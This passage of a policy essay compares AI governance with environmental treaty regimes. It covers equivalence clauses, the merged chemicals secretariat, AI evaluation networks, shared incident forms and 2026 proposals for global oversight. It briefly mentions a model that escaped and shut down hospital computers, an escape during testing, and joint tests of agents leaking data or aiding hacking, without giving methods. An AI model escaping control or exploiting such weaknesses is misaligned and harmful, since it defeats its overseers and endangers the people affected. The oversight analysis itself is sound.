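When a developer can choose among several accepted rules, it has a reason to choose the weakest. The separate Illinois bill would have made this easy by counting compliance with any other state's "substantially similar" framework as compliance with its own requirements. No agency would have approved the other states' frameworks in advance. A state that wanted to attract AI companies could have written a slightly weaker law, and developers could have followed that law to satisfy the Illinois bill.

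Small concessions can add up if authorities also accept the rules that their partners accept. Suppose New York treats another state's 80-hour deadline as substantially equivalent to its own 72-hour deadline. That state accepts a third state's 90 hours, and the third accepts a fourth's 100. If New York accepted every rule in this chain, a developer could take 100 hours in New York, although New York had approved only 80. To prevent this, each authority should accept only the rules it has examined itself.

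An accepted rule can also become weaker later. California and New York must withdraw a designation when the rule no longer qualifies, but someone has to notice the change first. Such changes can happen quickly. Ontario joined California and Quebec's carbon market in January 2018, and a new provincial government abandoned Ontario's carbon market that summer. California and Quebec had to block transfers of permits from Ontario at short notice. State agencies could reduce this risk by making each designation expire after, say, two years unless they renew it, and by suspending it automatically if the other authority changes its rule.

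Some flexibility may be justified. A federal rule might allow 80 hours for a report instead of 72 but require a much better account of what went wrong, and the public could be safer with that report than with a hurried one. Requiring an exact match would exclude such a rule and might make the clauses useless. "Substantially equivalent" lets an agency use its judgement, but also lets companies lobby over what counts as equivalent. Agencies could compare the rules duty by duty and publish the result, so that outsiders can see which protections would be lost if a developer switched.

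An equivalence test can only be as demanding as the state law it protects. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that SB 53 was too weak to become the national rule, partly because regulators could not update its requirements as the technology changed. The group wanted federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce safety standards. A federal law could match California's reporting duties exactly without giving agencies that power. California's agency would still have good grounds to designate the law, because the state's clause was not meant to test whether California's own rules are strict enough.

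## Shared bodies, reporting and science

Authorities that won't accept one another's rules as equivalent can still share staff, meetings, forms or scientific advice without changing any rules. Environmental treaties have had such arrangements for more than twenty years, and the most extensive are those among three treaties on chemicals and waste.

### How three chemicals treaties came to share a secretariat

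The three treaties cover different stages in the life of a dangerous chemical. For PCBs, the industrial chemicals in the S.D. Myers dispute, the Stockholm Convention of 2001 bans production, the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 lets countries refuse imports, and the Basel Convention governs trade in the waste. Each treaty used to have its own secretariat, the permanent staff who organise meetings and help members carry out their duties.

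By 2005 all three secretariats had offices in Geneva. A year later Switzerland, supported by Norway and Senegal, proposed a single head for them, according to IISD's *Building an effective future proof international chemicals and waste regime*. The Stockholm Convention's members did not accept the proposal, but the members of the three treaties agreed to set up a joint working group with 15 representatives from each treaty.

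*Lessons Learned from the BRS Conventions Synergies Process* (Boljkovac, Schally and Dodds, 2026) describes how the conferences of the three treaties adopted matching decisions, one after another, in 2008 and 2009. In February 2010 they met at the same time in Bali and approved a joint head. Requiring each conference to adopt its own decision made the process slow, but it also let any of the three stop it, which probably reassured governments that feared losing control.

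The joint head took up the post in April 2011. In a decision that year, published by InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties, the members expressed regret that the late appointment had delayed the reorganisation. They also let the new head decide how many staff the secretariat needed and how to organise them.

The treaties now share lawyers, computer systems, finance staff, public information and fundraising. Their budget cycles and audits are aligned, and their conferences meet together or back to back. But the treaties remain separate, with different members, and each conference still makes its own decisions. Part of the Rotterdam secretariat also stayed outside the merger, in Rome, because the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization runs that part.

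### What the merger saved and what it changed

The secretariat estimated that the changes would save between $2.28 million and $2.55 million in 2012 and 2013, a little over $1 million a year. The first official review, *Review of the arrangements adopted pursuant to the "Synergies Decisions"* (Risby and Amador, 2013), could not check this estimate because there was no baseline to compare it with. A full account would also subtract the cost of the studies and extra meetings, which Switzerland and other donors helped pay for. Some of the saving is easy to believe because one executive post replaced three (Global Issues, *How Clustering Multilateral Environmental Agreements Can Bring Multiple Benefits to the Environment*, 2025).

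Members wanted the savings to go towards helping countries carry out the treaties, but Risby and Amador's review found no observable improvement in how countries did this. Some countries had set up committees to coordinate their ministries, but Brazil and Uruguay had started theirs years before the merger. The review also found that the regional centres, which train officials in developing countries, had hardly become involved.

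The review was too early and too narrow to be conclusive. It ended in August 2012, only months after the new secretariat began work. Its field visits covered three countries, and its interviews and questionnaire reached too few developing countries. The three conferences ordered a second review in 2013, according to BRS Conventions' *2013 Review of arrangements*.

The British consultancy Moore Stephens carried out the second review in 2016. It interviewed 100 people, received about 150 survey responses and made 40 recommendations, according to BRS Conventions' *2017 Review of arrangements*. Boljkovac and colleagues want other treaties to follow the same path, but they summarise the review's conclusion as clear organisational benefits that were "incremental and managerial rather than transformative". They add that developing countries still lacked laboratories, expertise and money for disposing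 of PCBs, and a shared legal team cannot supply those.

The shared secretariat did not settle political disputes either. IISD reported that at the 2017 joint conferences, members of the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions again failed to agree on procedures for dealing with countries that break the rules. Rotterdam's members adopted one in 2019, after a vote, and Stockholm's did so in 2023.

A small country may have only one or two chemicals specialists, and since the merger they can attend one set of meetings instead of three. This can allow the country to take part when it would otherwise have stayed away, a benefit that mostly doesn't appear in budget figures.

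### Why the biodiversity treaties cooperated less

Six biodiversity treaties have a looser arrangement. Their secretariats formed a liaison group in 2004, at the request of the biodiversity convention's members. The six are that convention, CITES, and the treaties on wetlands, migratory species, world heritage and crop genetics. The three "Rio conventions", on climate, biodiversity and desertification, have had a similar group since 2001. Secretariats use these groups to exchange information and plan joint work, but cannot commit the treaties' members to anything.

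Cooperation among the biodiversity treaties has produced some results, including technical guidance, standard species names and joint field missions. For *Managing synergistic interplay*, Velázquez Gomar interviewed 25 secretariat officials and outside experts in 2011 and 2012 to find out why cooperation had not produced more.

Much of the trouble came from inequality between the treaties. The biodiversity convention had the broadest mandate and the most money, and the other secretariats suspected it of using the group to push its own agenda. Some sent junior staff or nobody at all. One interviewee complained that the convention asked the others to join in something it had "already pre-cooked". The smaller treaties also adopted the biodiversity convention's ideas about sustainable use, while their own aims had little effect on its policies.

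Workload was a more ordinary obstacle. Three or four people at the World Heritage Centre had to monitor more than 200 natural sites, so they gave meetings with other secretariats lower priority. Governments could have ordered more cooperation or paid for it, but they were rarely involved. Cooperation therefore depended heavily on whether the heads of the secretariats got along. Relations between CITES and the biodiversity convention, for example, improved after CITES appointed a new head in 2010.

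Even when treaties formally agreed on a goal, their work changed little. The other treaties backed the biodiversity convention's target of significantly slowing the loss of species and habitats by 2010, but several counted their existing work towards it. A secretariat official said of a similar exercise, "We are not necessarily doing anything different".

These interviews are old, and officials describing a rivalry may blame the other side. Still, the interviews explain why the biodiversity treaties could not easily copy the chemicals merger. The UN Environment Programme ran all three chemicals secretariats, or the relevant part of them, in one building. It ran only three of the six biodiversity secretariats, and those were in Montreal, Geneva and Bonn. Boljkovac and colleagues call location a second-order issue now that people can work together remotely. That is true of the daily work, but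 if a secretariat left, its host country would still lose income and the secretariat might lose some independence.

Governments returned to the problem in December 2025, when the UN Environment Assembly adopted a resolution on helping countries carry out several environmental treaties together, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). The resolution supports the Bern Process, a series of informal meetings held since 2019 that includes governments as well as secretariats. The Assembly dropped a separate draft resolution that would have invited governments to put the secretariats of future treaties in Nairobi, as Down To Earth's *UN Environmental Assembly drops resolution on strengthening UNEP Nairobi headquarters* reported.

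The UN is also reviewing its environmental work as part of UN80, a reform programme launched in 2025. According to IISD's *UN80 update addresses efforts to reform environmental governance* (2026), preliminary findings in June 2026 cited the chemicals treaties as proof that shared administration is possible. The findings recommended harmonised reporting and more shared administration. UN member states would have to agree to these proposals.

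### What the AI bodies share

AI governance has no counterpart to the chemicals secretariat, but several of its bodies resemble the liaison groups, and each shares a different kind of information.

| Body | What it shares | Who takes part | Main results or milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Methods for testing models | Public institutes from nine countries and the EU | Three joint tests; first guidance on best practice in July 2026 |
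| OECD reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process | Developers' accounts of how they manage risk | Any developer that volunteers | First 20 reports in April 2025 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies' knowledge of threats and weaknesses | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later joined by Amazon and Meta | Information-sharing agreement in March 2025 |
| International AI Safety Report | A summary of the research | About 100 experts, with advisers from some 30 countries | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |
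| UN scientific panel on AI | A yearly scientific assessment | 40 experts | Members appointed in February 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments' experience and views | UN member states and others | First meeting scheduled for July 2026 |

None of these bodies can order a developer to do anything. Under its framework, the OECD asks every developer the same questions so that readers can compare the answers, but the companies write the answers themselves. The questions are based on a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets companies warn each other about a newly discovered weakness but doesn't oblige them to tell a regulator.

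The network of institutes comes closest to joint work. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its new name, adopted in December 2025, omits "safety". The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network has refocused on the science of evaluation. The institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, became the network's coordinator when the name changed, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The other members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

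The network's second joint test, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, published in July 2025, covered agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to complete a task. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from every member except the United States.

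Singapore led one half, which gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether they would leak private information or help with fraud. Even the best combinations of model and risk passed only about 60 to 70 percent of the time, compared with about 99 percent in an earlier test of ordinary conversation. The two tests used different models and tasks, so the gap only weakly suggests that agents are less safe. The institutes also tried using other models as judges, which disagreed with human reviewers 23 to 28 percent of the time and were too lenient in most languages.

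The other half, led by Britain, measured hacking ability. The EU's AI Office was one of the three members that ran these tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The models ran into faults in the test software on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. An institute that did not read the records closely might therefore have judged a model less capable than it was.

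Differences like these matter if one authority is to rely on another's results. A regulator in Brussels can make little use of a British finding that a model is safe unless it knows how many attempts the model had and whether the test worked. The network's guidance of July 2026 covers such details, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The joint tests were not meant to support decisions about particular products, and their organisers did not name the models.

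### Several scientific bodies on one subject

Sharing science requires less of governments than sharing a secretariat, because each government can draw its own conclusions from the science. Environmental policy has three international science panels, on climate, biodiversity and chemicals, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) calls "the trifecta". The UN80 assessment found that such bodies rarely link their work, and that their global findings seldom reach national officials in a usable form.

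AI also has three such bodies: the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel and the EU's scientific panel, which advises on the AI Act. They overlap more because all three study AI as a whole. Uuk reports that the EU panel's leaders met the Act's other advisory bodies in November 2026 to look for ways to work together.

Some duplication is useful here. If independent groups of experts reach the same conclusion about a risk, legislators have more reason to believe it than if one group had written all the reports. The groups also have different strengths. The UN panel answers to nearly all the world's governments, although the United States voted against appointing its members, and the panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI. The International AI Safety Report has the backing of fewer governments but can be updated within months. The climate panel takes several years over each full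 assessment, and governments approve its summary line by line. Their approval makes it harder for them to disown the findings later, but AI would have changed a great deal by the time such a report appeared.

The main danger is that governments welcome the reports and then do nothing with them, as happened with the 2010 target under the smaller biodiversity treaties. A science body needs a reader who has to make a decision. California's technology department will be one such reader, because it reviews the state's thresholds every year.

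### A common incident form

Reporting is where AI authorities could most easily borrow from the chemicals treaties. The developer of the escaped model that shut down hospital computers, for example, would have to report to the AI Office and three states by different deadlines. The authorities could use a common form without changing these deadlines. The first page would cover what they all need to know, such as the date, the model, what happened and whether the danger has passed. Further pages would cover what only one of them requires, such as the European analysis of the root cause.

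Developers would have only slightly less work, since a first report can be short. Officials would benefit more, because a shared reference number on the form would let them see that reports to five offices in four jurisdictions concerned one event. It would also keep researchers from counting that event several times.

This probably needs no new legislation. California's law requires a report to include only four things: the date, the reasons the event counts as an incident, a short description, and whether it involved a model the developer was using internally. The state's emergency office could put those items on a form that other authorities also use. The OECD's common list of 29 criteria for describing AI incidents, published in February 2025, would be a good starting point.

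The environmental record gives some reason to doubt that AI safety frameworks will agree on a common form for incident reports. Experts at a Nordic meeting in 2010 named harmonised reporting as one of the five areas where the biodiversity treaties most needed joint action, and the UN was still recommending it in 2026. But the AI form should be much easier to agree on, because an incident report covers one event at one company, while a national biodiversity report covers years of work by many ministries.

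Companies will object that a shared form could spread their trade secrets, or send a mistaken first account to five offices instead of one. The authorities can limit both risks by keeping the first page to basic facts and sending the other pages only to the office that requires them. A common form also doesn't require a common database. California's officials can pass incident reports to the federal government and state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, but only under an agreement that protects it.

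### A shared table of obligations

Authorities could also publish a table that matches their requirements line by line. Law firms and CSIS already produce such comparisons, but a developer cannot rely on them if a regulator disagrees. An official version would help most with duties that look alike but differ in substance. For example, it could show that describing outside testing is enough under California law, while the Code of Practice normally requires the testing itself.

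The table needs the fewest resources of these tools and is the easiest to misuse. A developer could use it to relabel existing work without improving any of it, as the secretariats did with the 2010 target. A table that listed only the similarities would encourage this. Someone would also have to update the table whenever one of the laws changed. The network of institutes is a poor candidate because it works on testing and most of its members don't enforce these laws. The three state agencies and the AI Office would have to maintain the table together.

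### Joint evaluation

Regulators could not use a form or a table to check whether a developer's statements are true. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from November 2026, which argued that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Joint evaluation would address this gap, because several authorities need the same facts about the same few models and most lack the resources to establish them alone.

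The first difficulty is getting access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but notes that it has no legal power to demand a model and depends on developers' goodwill. That goodwill looked uncertain in September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The AI Office is in a stronger position because the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model and evaluate it. Other institutes could help the AI Office design the tests without handling the model.

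National security is a harder objection, because a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help an attacker, and a government may prefer to keep a newly discovered weakness to itself. Canada's institute has proposed "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous data and ways around a model's safeguards. Other institutes could then judge the quality of the test but not fully repeat it.

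The United States has meanwhile set up its own voluntary scheme for testing AI models' hacking ability (Stanciuc, August 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The country remains active in the network, and its institute hosted the December 2025 meeting. But NIST (2026), the institute's parent agency, wrote that it would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". Other members also use it to advance their own interests, though less openly. The danger is that smaller members will come to see the network as a tool of the strongest ones, as happened among the smaller treaties in the biodiversity liaison group.

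Unequal capacity makes this more likely. In the third joint test, Kenya contributed new tasks, translated material into Kiswahili and helped analyse the hacking results, while Britain, Australia and the AI Office ran the hacking tests. This division of labour was sensible and covered languages that the larger institutes might have neglected. But a country that never runs the tests has to trust those that do. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision a test is meant to inform, and to begin with a quick check. A small institute could follow that advice by repeating a sample of a larger partner's tests.

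Pairs of institutes may cooperate more closely than the whole network. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). "Explore" is a weak commitment, but two close allies that already exchange intelligence are much more likely to trust each other with a dangerous test result than ten members with different security rules.

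## One organisation or many

Britain and Canada each chose a partner they already trusted. Other governments want a single international institution for AI safety that any country could join. Environmental policymakers debated a similar idea, a World Environment Organization, on and off for about four decades and never created one.

### The World Environment Organization

When governments founded the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) in 1972, they made it a programme of the UN General Assembly rather than a specialised agency like the World Health Organization, which has its own founding treaty and can require yearly contributions from its members. UNEP relies mostly on donations and has no general power over environmental treaties. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) notes that when treaties overlap or compete, their members don't have to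 let UNEP decide who is responsible. The paper attributes turf wars, wasted effort and contradictory policies to this.

In 1997 Germany, Brazil, Singapore and South Africa proposed a global umbrella organisation for the environment. Two years later Renato Ruggiero, then head of the WTO, called for an environmental counterpart to it. Supporters argued that one organisation would end the duplication of staff, meetings and reports, which left small countries unable to afford to attend some talks. They said it could also settle conflicts between treaties and speak for the environment in trade disputes. The proposals ranged from turning UNEP into an agency to putting all the treaties under one decision-making body.

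Oberthür and Gehring argued in a 2004 article that putting a new organisation above the existing environmental treaties would not do much good. If each treaty's members kept making their own decisions, the organisation would change little. If it took over those decisions, governments could bargain across unrelated subjects, and a country that wanted a concession on fishing could hold up a deal on chemicals.

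Their count of 163 interactions, published two years later, strengthened this reply. Overlap within environmental policy was mostly helpful, so a merger would mainly have reorganised relationships that already worked. Most of the harm came from interactions with other fields, such as trade, which would have remained outside a World Environment Organization. Supporters could still argue that a stronger organisation would have defended the environment better in those conflicts. But size alone would not have made it as strong as the WTO, which owes much of its strength to binding rulings and members' fear of losing access to markets. An environmental organisation would have needed comparable powers.

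The proposal failed mainly because powerful countries did not want it. In 2007, 46 governments backed a French version, but the United States, China, Russia and India stayed out. At the Rio+20 conference in 2012, the EU and the African Union asked for at least a specialised agency, and the United States and several large developing countries refused. Governments settled for opening UNEP's 58-member council to every UN member and promising UNEP steadier funding. Even the mildest version, which would have left every treaty's decisions alone, did not pass, so academic objections to a powerful central body probably mattered less than governments' reluctance to create another agency.

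### Seeds, whales and the choice of forum

When several bodies govern one subject, governments can choose where to raise an issue, as Chile and the EU did over swordfish. In their 2004 article on regime complexes, Kal Raustiala and David Victor traced this forum shopping in the rules on plant genetic resources, the seeds and other plant material that breeders use to develop new crops.

For most of the twentieth century, governments treated traditional crop varieties as a common heritage that anyone could collect, but breeders could claim exclusive rights over new varieties they developed from them. Developing countries, where much of the world's crop diversity is found, objected that their farmers' seeds were free while companies' seeds were not. They took the complaint to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), where every country has one vote. In 1983 its members declared all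 plant genetic resources a common heritage, including breeders' newest lines. The declaration was not binding, and several countries with large seed industries rejected the inclusion of breeders' lines.

Cihon and colleagues recount that industrialised countries resisted attempts to handle intellectual property in the UN's trade and development conference, tried to push it to the World Intellectual Property Organization, and finally moved it to the WTO over developing countries' protests. A country that wanted the WTO's trade benefits also had to accept its patent rules. Developing countries meanwhile used the biodiversity talks to replace common heritage with national control. By 1994, the same seed could belong to everyone under one agreement, belong to its country of origin under another, and be patentable under a third.

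Raustiala and Victor concluded that rules made elsewhere always limit what negotiators in a regime complex can agree on. Contradictions arise mostly where the regimes overlap. Governments often cover these with vague wording and work out what it means when they apply the rules.

The seed dispute also shows how a change of forum can help. Under the biodiversity convention, a breeder might need consent from each country that had supplied a plant. This can work for a single medicinal herb but not for a modern wheat, which can descend from dozens of varieties from many countries. FAO members therefore negotiated a separate treaty, adopted in 2001, that put 64 crops and forage plants into a common pool with standard terms. Soybeans and some other important crops were left out because governments could not agree to share them. The treaty took seven years to negotiate, but without it the biodiversity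 convention's general rule would probably have worked badly for crops for much longer.

Japan and Norway tried forum shopping in the dispute over whales, and failed. The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits, and CITES restricts trade in endangered species. In 1982 the commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, and CITES members matched the decision with a trade ban. Japan and Norway could not get the three-quarters of the commission's votes needed to lift the suspension, so from the 1990s they asked CITES members to reopen trade in minke whales, which requires only a two-thirds majority.

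Japan and Norway had a reasonable argument for easing the CITES restrictions on trade in minke whales, because CITES is meant to protect species at risk of extinction and some minke populations were large. In 1997 a Norwegian proposal to ease them won a narrow majority, but not the two-thirds it needed. Opponents argued that CITES should not undermine the International Whaling Commission, which had asked for its help. Many of the same governments belonged to both bodies, so Japan and Norway faced much the same opposition in each. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

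Forum shopping tends to weaken rules when it lets a country escape an obligation or, as Cihon and colleagues put it, lets a government satisfy its voters by moving an issue to a "toothless forum". But it can break a deadlock when countries that want a stronger rule go ahead without those blocking it. When UN weapons talks produced too little on landmines, campaigners and friendly governments negotiated a separate agreement, the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, that banned them outright.

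Russia and the United States never joined that treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because of the threat from Russia. So bypassing a country that blocks agreement works only as long as the members can tolerate it doing what they have banned. Countries could tolerate whaling by others, but a dangerous AI model would be much harder to tolerate because a developer in one country can release it to the whole world.

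### When side effects favour a merger

In a 2012 article, the political scientists Tana Johnson and Johannes Urpelainen argued that governments are more likely to combine two regimes when action on one issue harms the other, and to keep them separate when it helps. This contradicts the common intuition that institutions should merge when they work well together. They illustrated the argument with the ozone and climate regimes.

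Some invented figures show why this could be so. Suppose ozone negotiators can replace a CFC with either an HFC that costs industry 1 unit but does 5 units of damage to the climate, or a harmless gas that costs industry 3. If they count only ozone and industry's costs, they choose the HFC, and the world loses 6 units instead of 3. Negotiators responsible for both ozone and climate would choose the harmless gas.

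Now suppose a faster CFC phase-out costs 2 units and brings 3 in ozone benefits and 4 in climate benefits. The ozone negotiators will adopt it for the ozone benefits alone. Bringing in the climate talks would add nothing, and would give a government opposed to climate action a chance to block the deal.

A helpful side effect is a good reason to keep two regimes apart, though, only if each has enough reason of its own to act. If the faster phase-out brought only 1 unit of ozone benefit, the ozone negotiators would reject it, even though its total benefit of 5 would far exceed its cost.

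The history fits the theory fairly well. Governments left the two regimes separate while the CFC phase-out was helping the climate. Once the HFCs that replaced CFCs were hurting it, they extended the ozone treaty to cover HFCs but did not merge the treaties. Even that took seven years from the first formal proposals in 2009, because countries such as India worried about the cost of switching. Cihon and colleagues treat the HFC problem as a failure caused by fragmentation. But nearly all the same governments belonged to both treaties, and they would have brought the same disagreement about money into a single organisation.

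The theory suggests that side effects give little reason to merge the three state laws on frontier AI models, because the laws have similar aims and each legislature had its own reasons to act. There is more to gain from deciding on security and safety together. A single authority responsible for both might have written the export directive of June 2026 to keep Anthropic's models from foreign hackers without excluding foreign safety researchers.

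But a merged authority helps only if it gives enough weight to both aims. In the ozone example, a joint body that valued the climate damage at 1 unit instead of 5 would still choose the HFC, because it would count 2 units against the HFC and 3 against the harmless gas. If a national security agency took over AI safety and gave it as little weight, it would make the same mistake with more power. In any case, California and the Pentagon could not choose to merge their rules.

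Having one organisation enforce two laws does not guarantee that its officials will coordinate them either. The European Commission enforces both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that now covers ChatGPT. Uuk summarises an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, who found that the main remaining gap between the two laws is institutional. She recommended that the Commission's two enforcement teams connect their risk assessments.

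### The case for and against one body for AI

Cihon, Maas and Kemp asked in 2020 what the history of international organisations implies for AI governance. They treated centralisation as a matter of degree, with trade near the centralised end and the environment near the other, and weighed six considerations.

| Consideration | Which way it points | Their main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Towards one body | The WTO influences even environmental talks, while UNEP cannot settle overlaps between treaties |
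| Cost and participation | Towards one body | Scattered meetings are expensive for poorer countries and civil society groups |
| Speed and adaptability | Towards several | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
| Wide membership or strict rules | Towards several | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
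| Forum shopping | Either way | Rich countries moved patent rules to the WTO, and campaigners took landmines out of stalled talks |
| Coordination | Either way | The WTO keeps trade rules consistent, but separate bodies also cut emissions at the climate convention's request |

Speed matters more for AI than for most subjects. If talks on an AI treaty began in January 2027 and followed Kyoto's timetable, the treaty would take effect around 2038. Larger groups also take longer to agree. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 needed 91 months in the round that began in 1986. They expected AI talks to be especially slow because a few countries have far more at stake than the rest, and companies know more about AI than governments do.

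They were most worried about locking in a bad design, which they called "a fate worse than fragmentation". A central body that collapsed could discredit better proposals for years. One that survived without achieving anything might be even worse, since governments could point to it whenever someone suggested a replacement. To reduce this risk, they suggested periodic renegotiation, clauses that end an arrangement unless members renew it, and a modular structure that lets countries join one part without the others.

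A single body would also give companies only one place to lobby. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that powerful companies may do well under fragmentation too, because they can afford to send people to every meeting. The American state laws suggest that separate forums can also help people who want stricter rules. Advocates of compulsory outside audits lost in California and New York and then won in Illinois. If one national legislature had decided the matter in 2025, they might have lost for good.

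The three authors expected fragmentation to continue for some time, so they advised governments to monitor whether the separate bodies were coordinating on their own. This meant checking whether the bodies' rules contradict each other, whether the bodies complement one another, and whether they take on issues that none of them yet covers. Researchers could find out by surveying experts, mapping the links between bodies and using software to compare texts. The OECD or the UN could then review the results regularly.

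This advice is sensible, but it includes no threshold for judging that fragmentation has failed. Without one, supporters of a central body can cite any gap as evidence for their view, and opponents can cite any joint project. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would make a good test. Uuk cites New York Times reporting that European enforcement was unclear in this case because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. If the bodies are organising themselves, some of them should agree within a year or two on who must report and investigate such an escape during testing.

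By 2024 the idea of one global agency had lost support. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that several institutions would suit AI better than one. Governments need to make progress on several tasks at once, including scientific assessment, common standards, wider access to the technology and international security. The right members differ by task. A scientific panel gains from including every country, while a security agreement may be possible only among a few, and some bodies need companies as formal members. Separate institutions can also start with voluntary commitments, without waiting for a treaty.

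The Carnegie paper accepts that such an arrangement can leave gaps and that rival powers may set up competing bodies. It recommends agreeing on shared principles early and including adversaries where possible, as Britain did when it invited China to its 2023 AI summit. It also warns that disputes among major powers can badly fragment the rules, as they did for cyberspace. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Cihon and colleagues did not recommend a central body either. The Carnegie paper is more confident that governments can choose the right members for each task, but this looks optimistic after 2026, when the country with the most important developers declined to join several of the main proposals.

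### Which rules the developers chose

AI developers choose forums too. Companies can separately sign each of the three chapters of the EU's Code of Practice, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. On 1 October 2026 President Trump offered several of the same companies an American alternative. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six technology companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that met the administration's AI task force.

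| Developer | EU Code of Practice, as of August 2025 | American accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | All three chapters | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | All three chapters | Not among the six |
| xAI, since bought by SpaceX | Safety and security only | Signed by SpaceX |
| Meta | None | Signed |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | None | Not among the six |

Meta argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI said it supported the safety chapter but thought other parts, especially those on copyright, would harm innovation. Letting companies sign individual chapters probably helped safety, because xAI might have refused a code it had to sign in full. It also let xAI avoid the commitments it liked least.

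A company gains less by refusing the Code than companies usually gain from forum shopping, because the AI Act's duties still apply. A developer must comply unless it leaves the European market, though it can choose how to show that it does.

No comparable federal law backs the American accord. It may still be useful, especially if the external auditor is independent and has real access to the companies' models. The risk is that companies will cite the accord as a reason to drop state or European rules that they can't leave at will. A first sign would be a signatory using it in a lawsuit or in lobbying against one of those laws.

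### The proposals of late 2026

Interest in a global institution revived after the incidents of that summer. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, including those of Finland and Norway (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). They came from every inhabited continent except South America, and included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Singapore and Australia and the president of the European Commission.

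The text proposes more than the monitoring body that news reports mostly described. It proposes that UN members "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability. It also calls on companies to accept compulsory testing before release, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. Agreeing to "explore" is a weak commitment, and the text does not specify who would pay for the institution or what would happen to a country that refused an inspection.

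The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the launch list of the twenty-nation coalition calling for a global AI oversight body, though the coalition remains open to other leaders. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, pointed out that the idea resembles one Anthropic had proposed.

Another declaration followed within two months. At a meeting in Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies promised to check leading models for dangerous abilities and to alert one another when something serious goes wrong (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). Finland backed this declaration too. Two similar promises about incident warnings leave a developer without one agreed place to send them, though the overlap may be harmless.

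Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to pursue a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for the compact, which has four elements. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

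Burnham does not propose a new organisation, which may make the compact easier to accept. But the G20 works by consensus, so one country can block the compact. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (enikos.gr, 2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" and says its obstacles include American reservations, Chinese ambitions, a tight timetable and disagreements inside the British government.

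Britain has also put the international talks ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Common standards could save it from writing rules it soon has to change. But if the talks stall, Britain will have neither a compact nor a law, and the government will have spent a year citing a forum that could not bind anyone.

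The Trump administration has consistently opposed new global institutions. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged countries to form partnerships among free-market economies instead (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, a White House official said the United States would ask G20 members not to create any new bodies for governing AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, called this argument procedural, because no one had yet proposed any rules and the United States was objecting to the bodies that could write them. Later that month, President Trump said AI should stay "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

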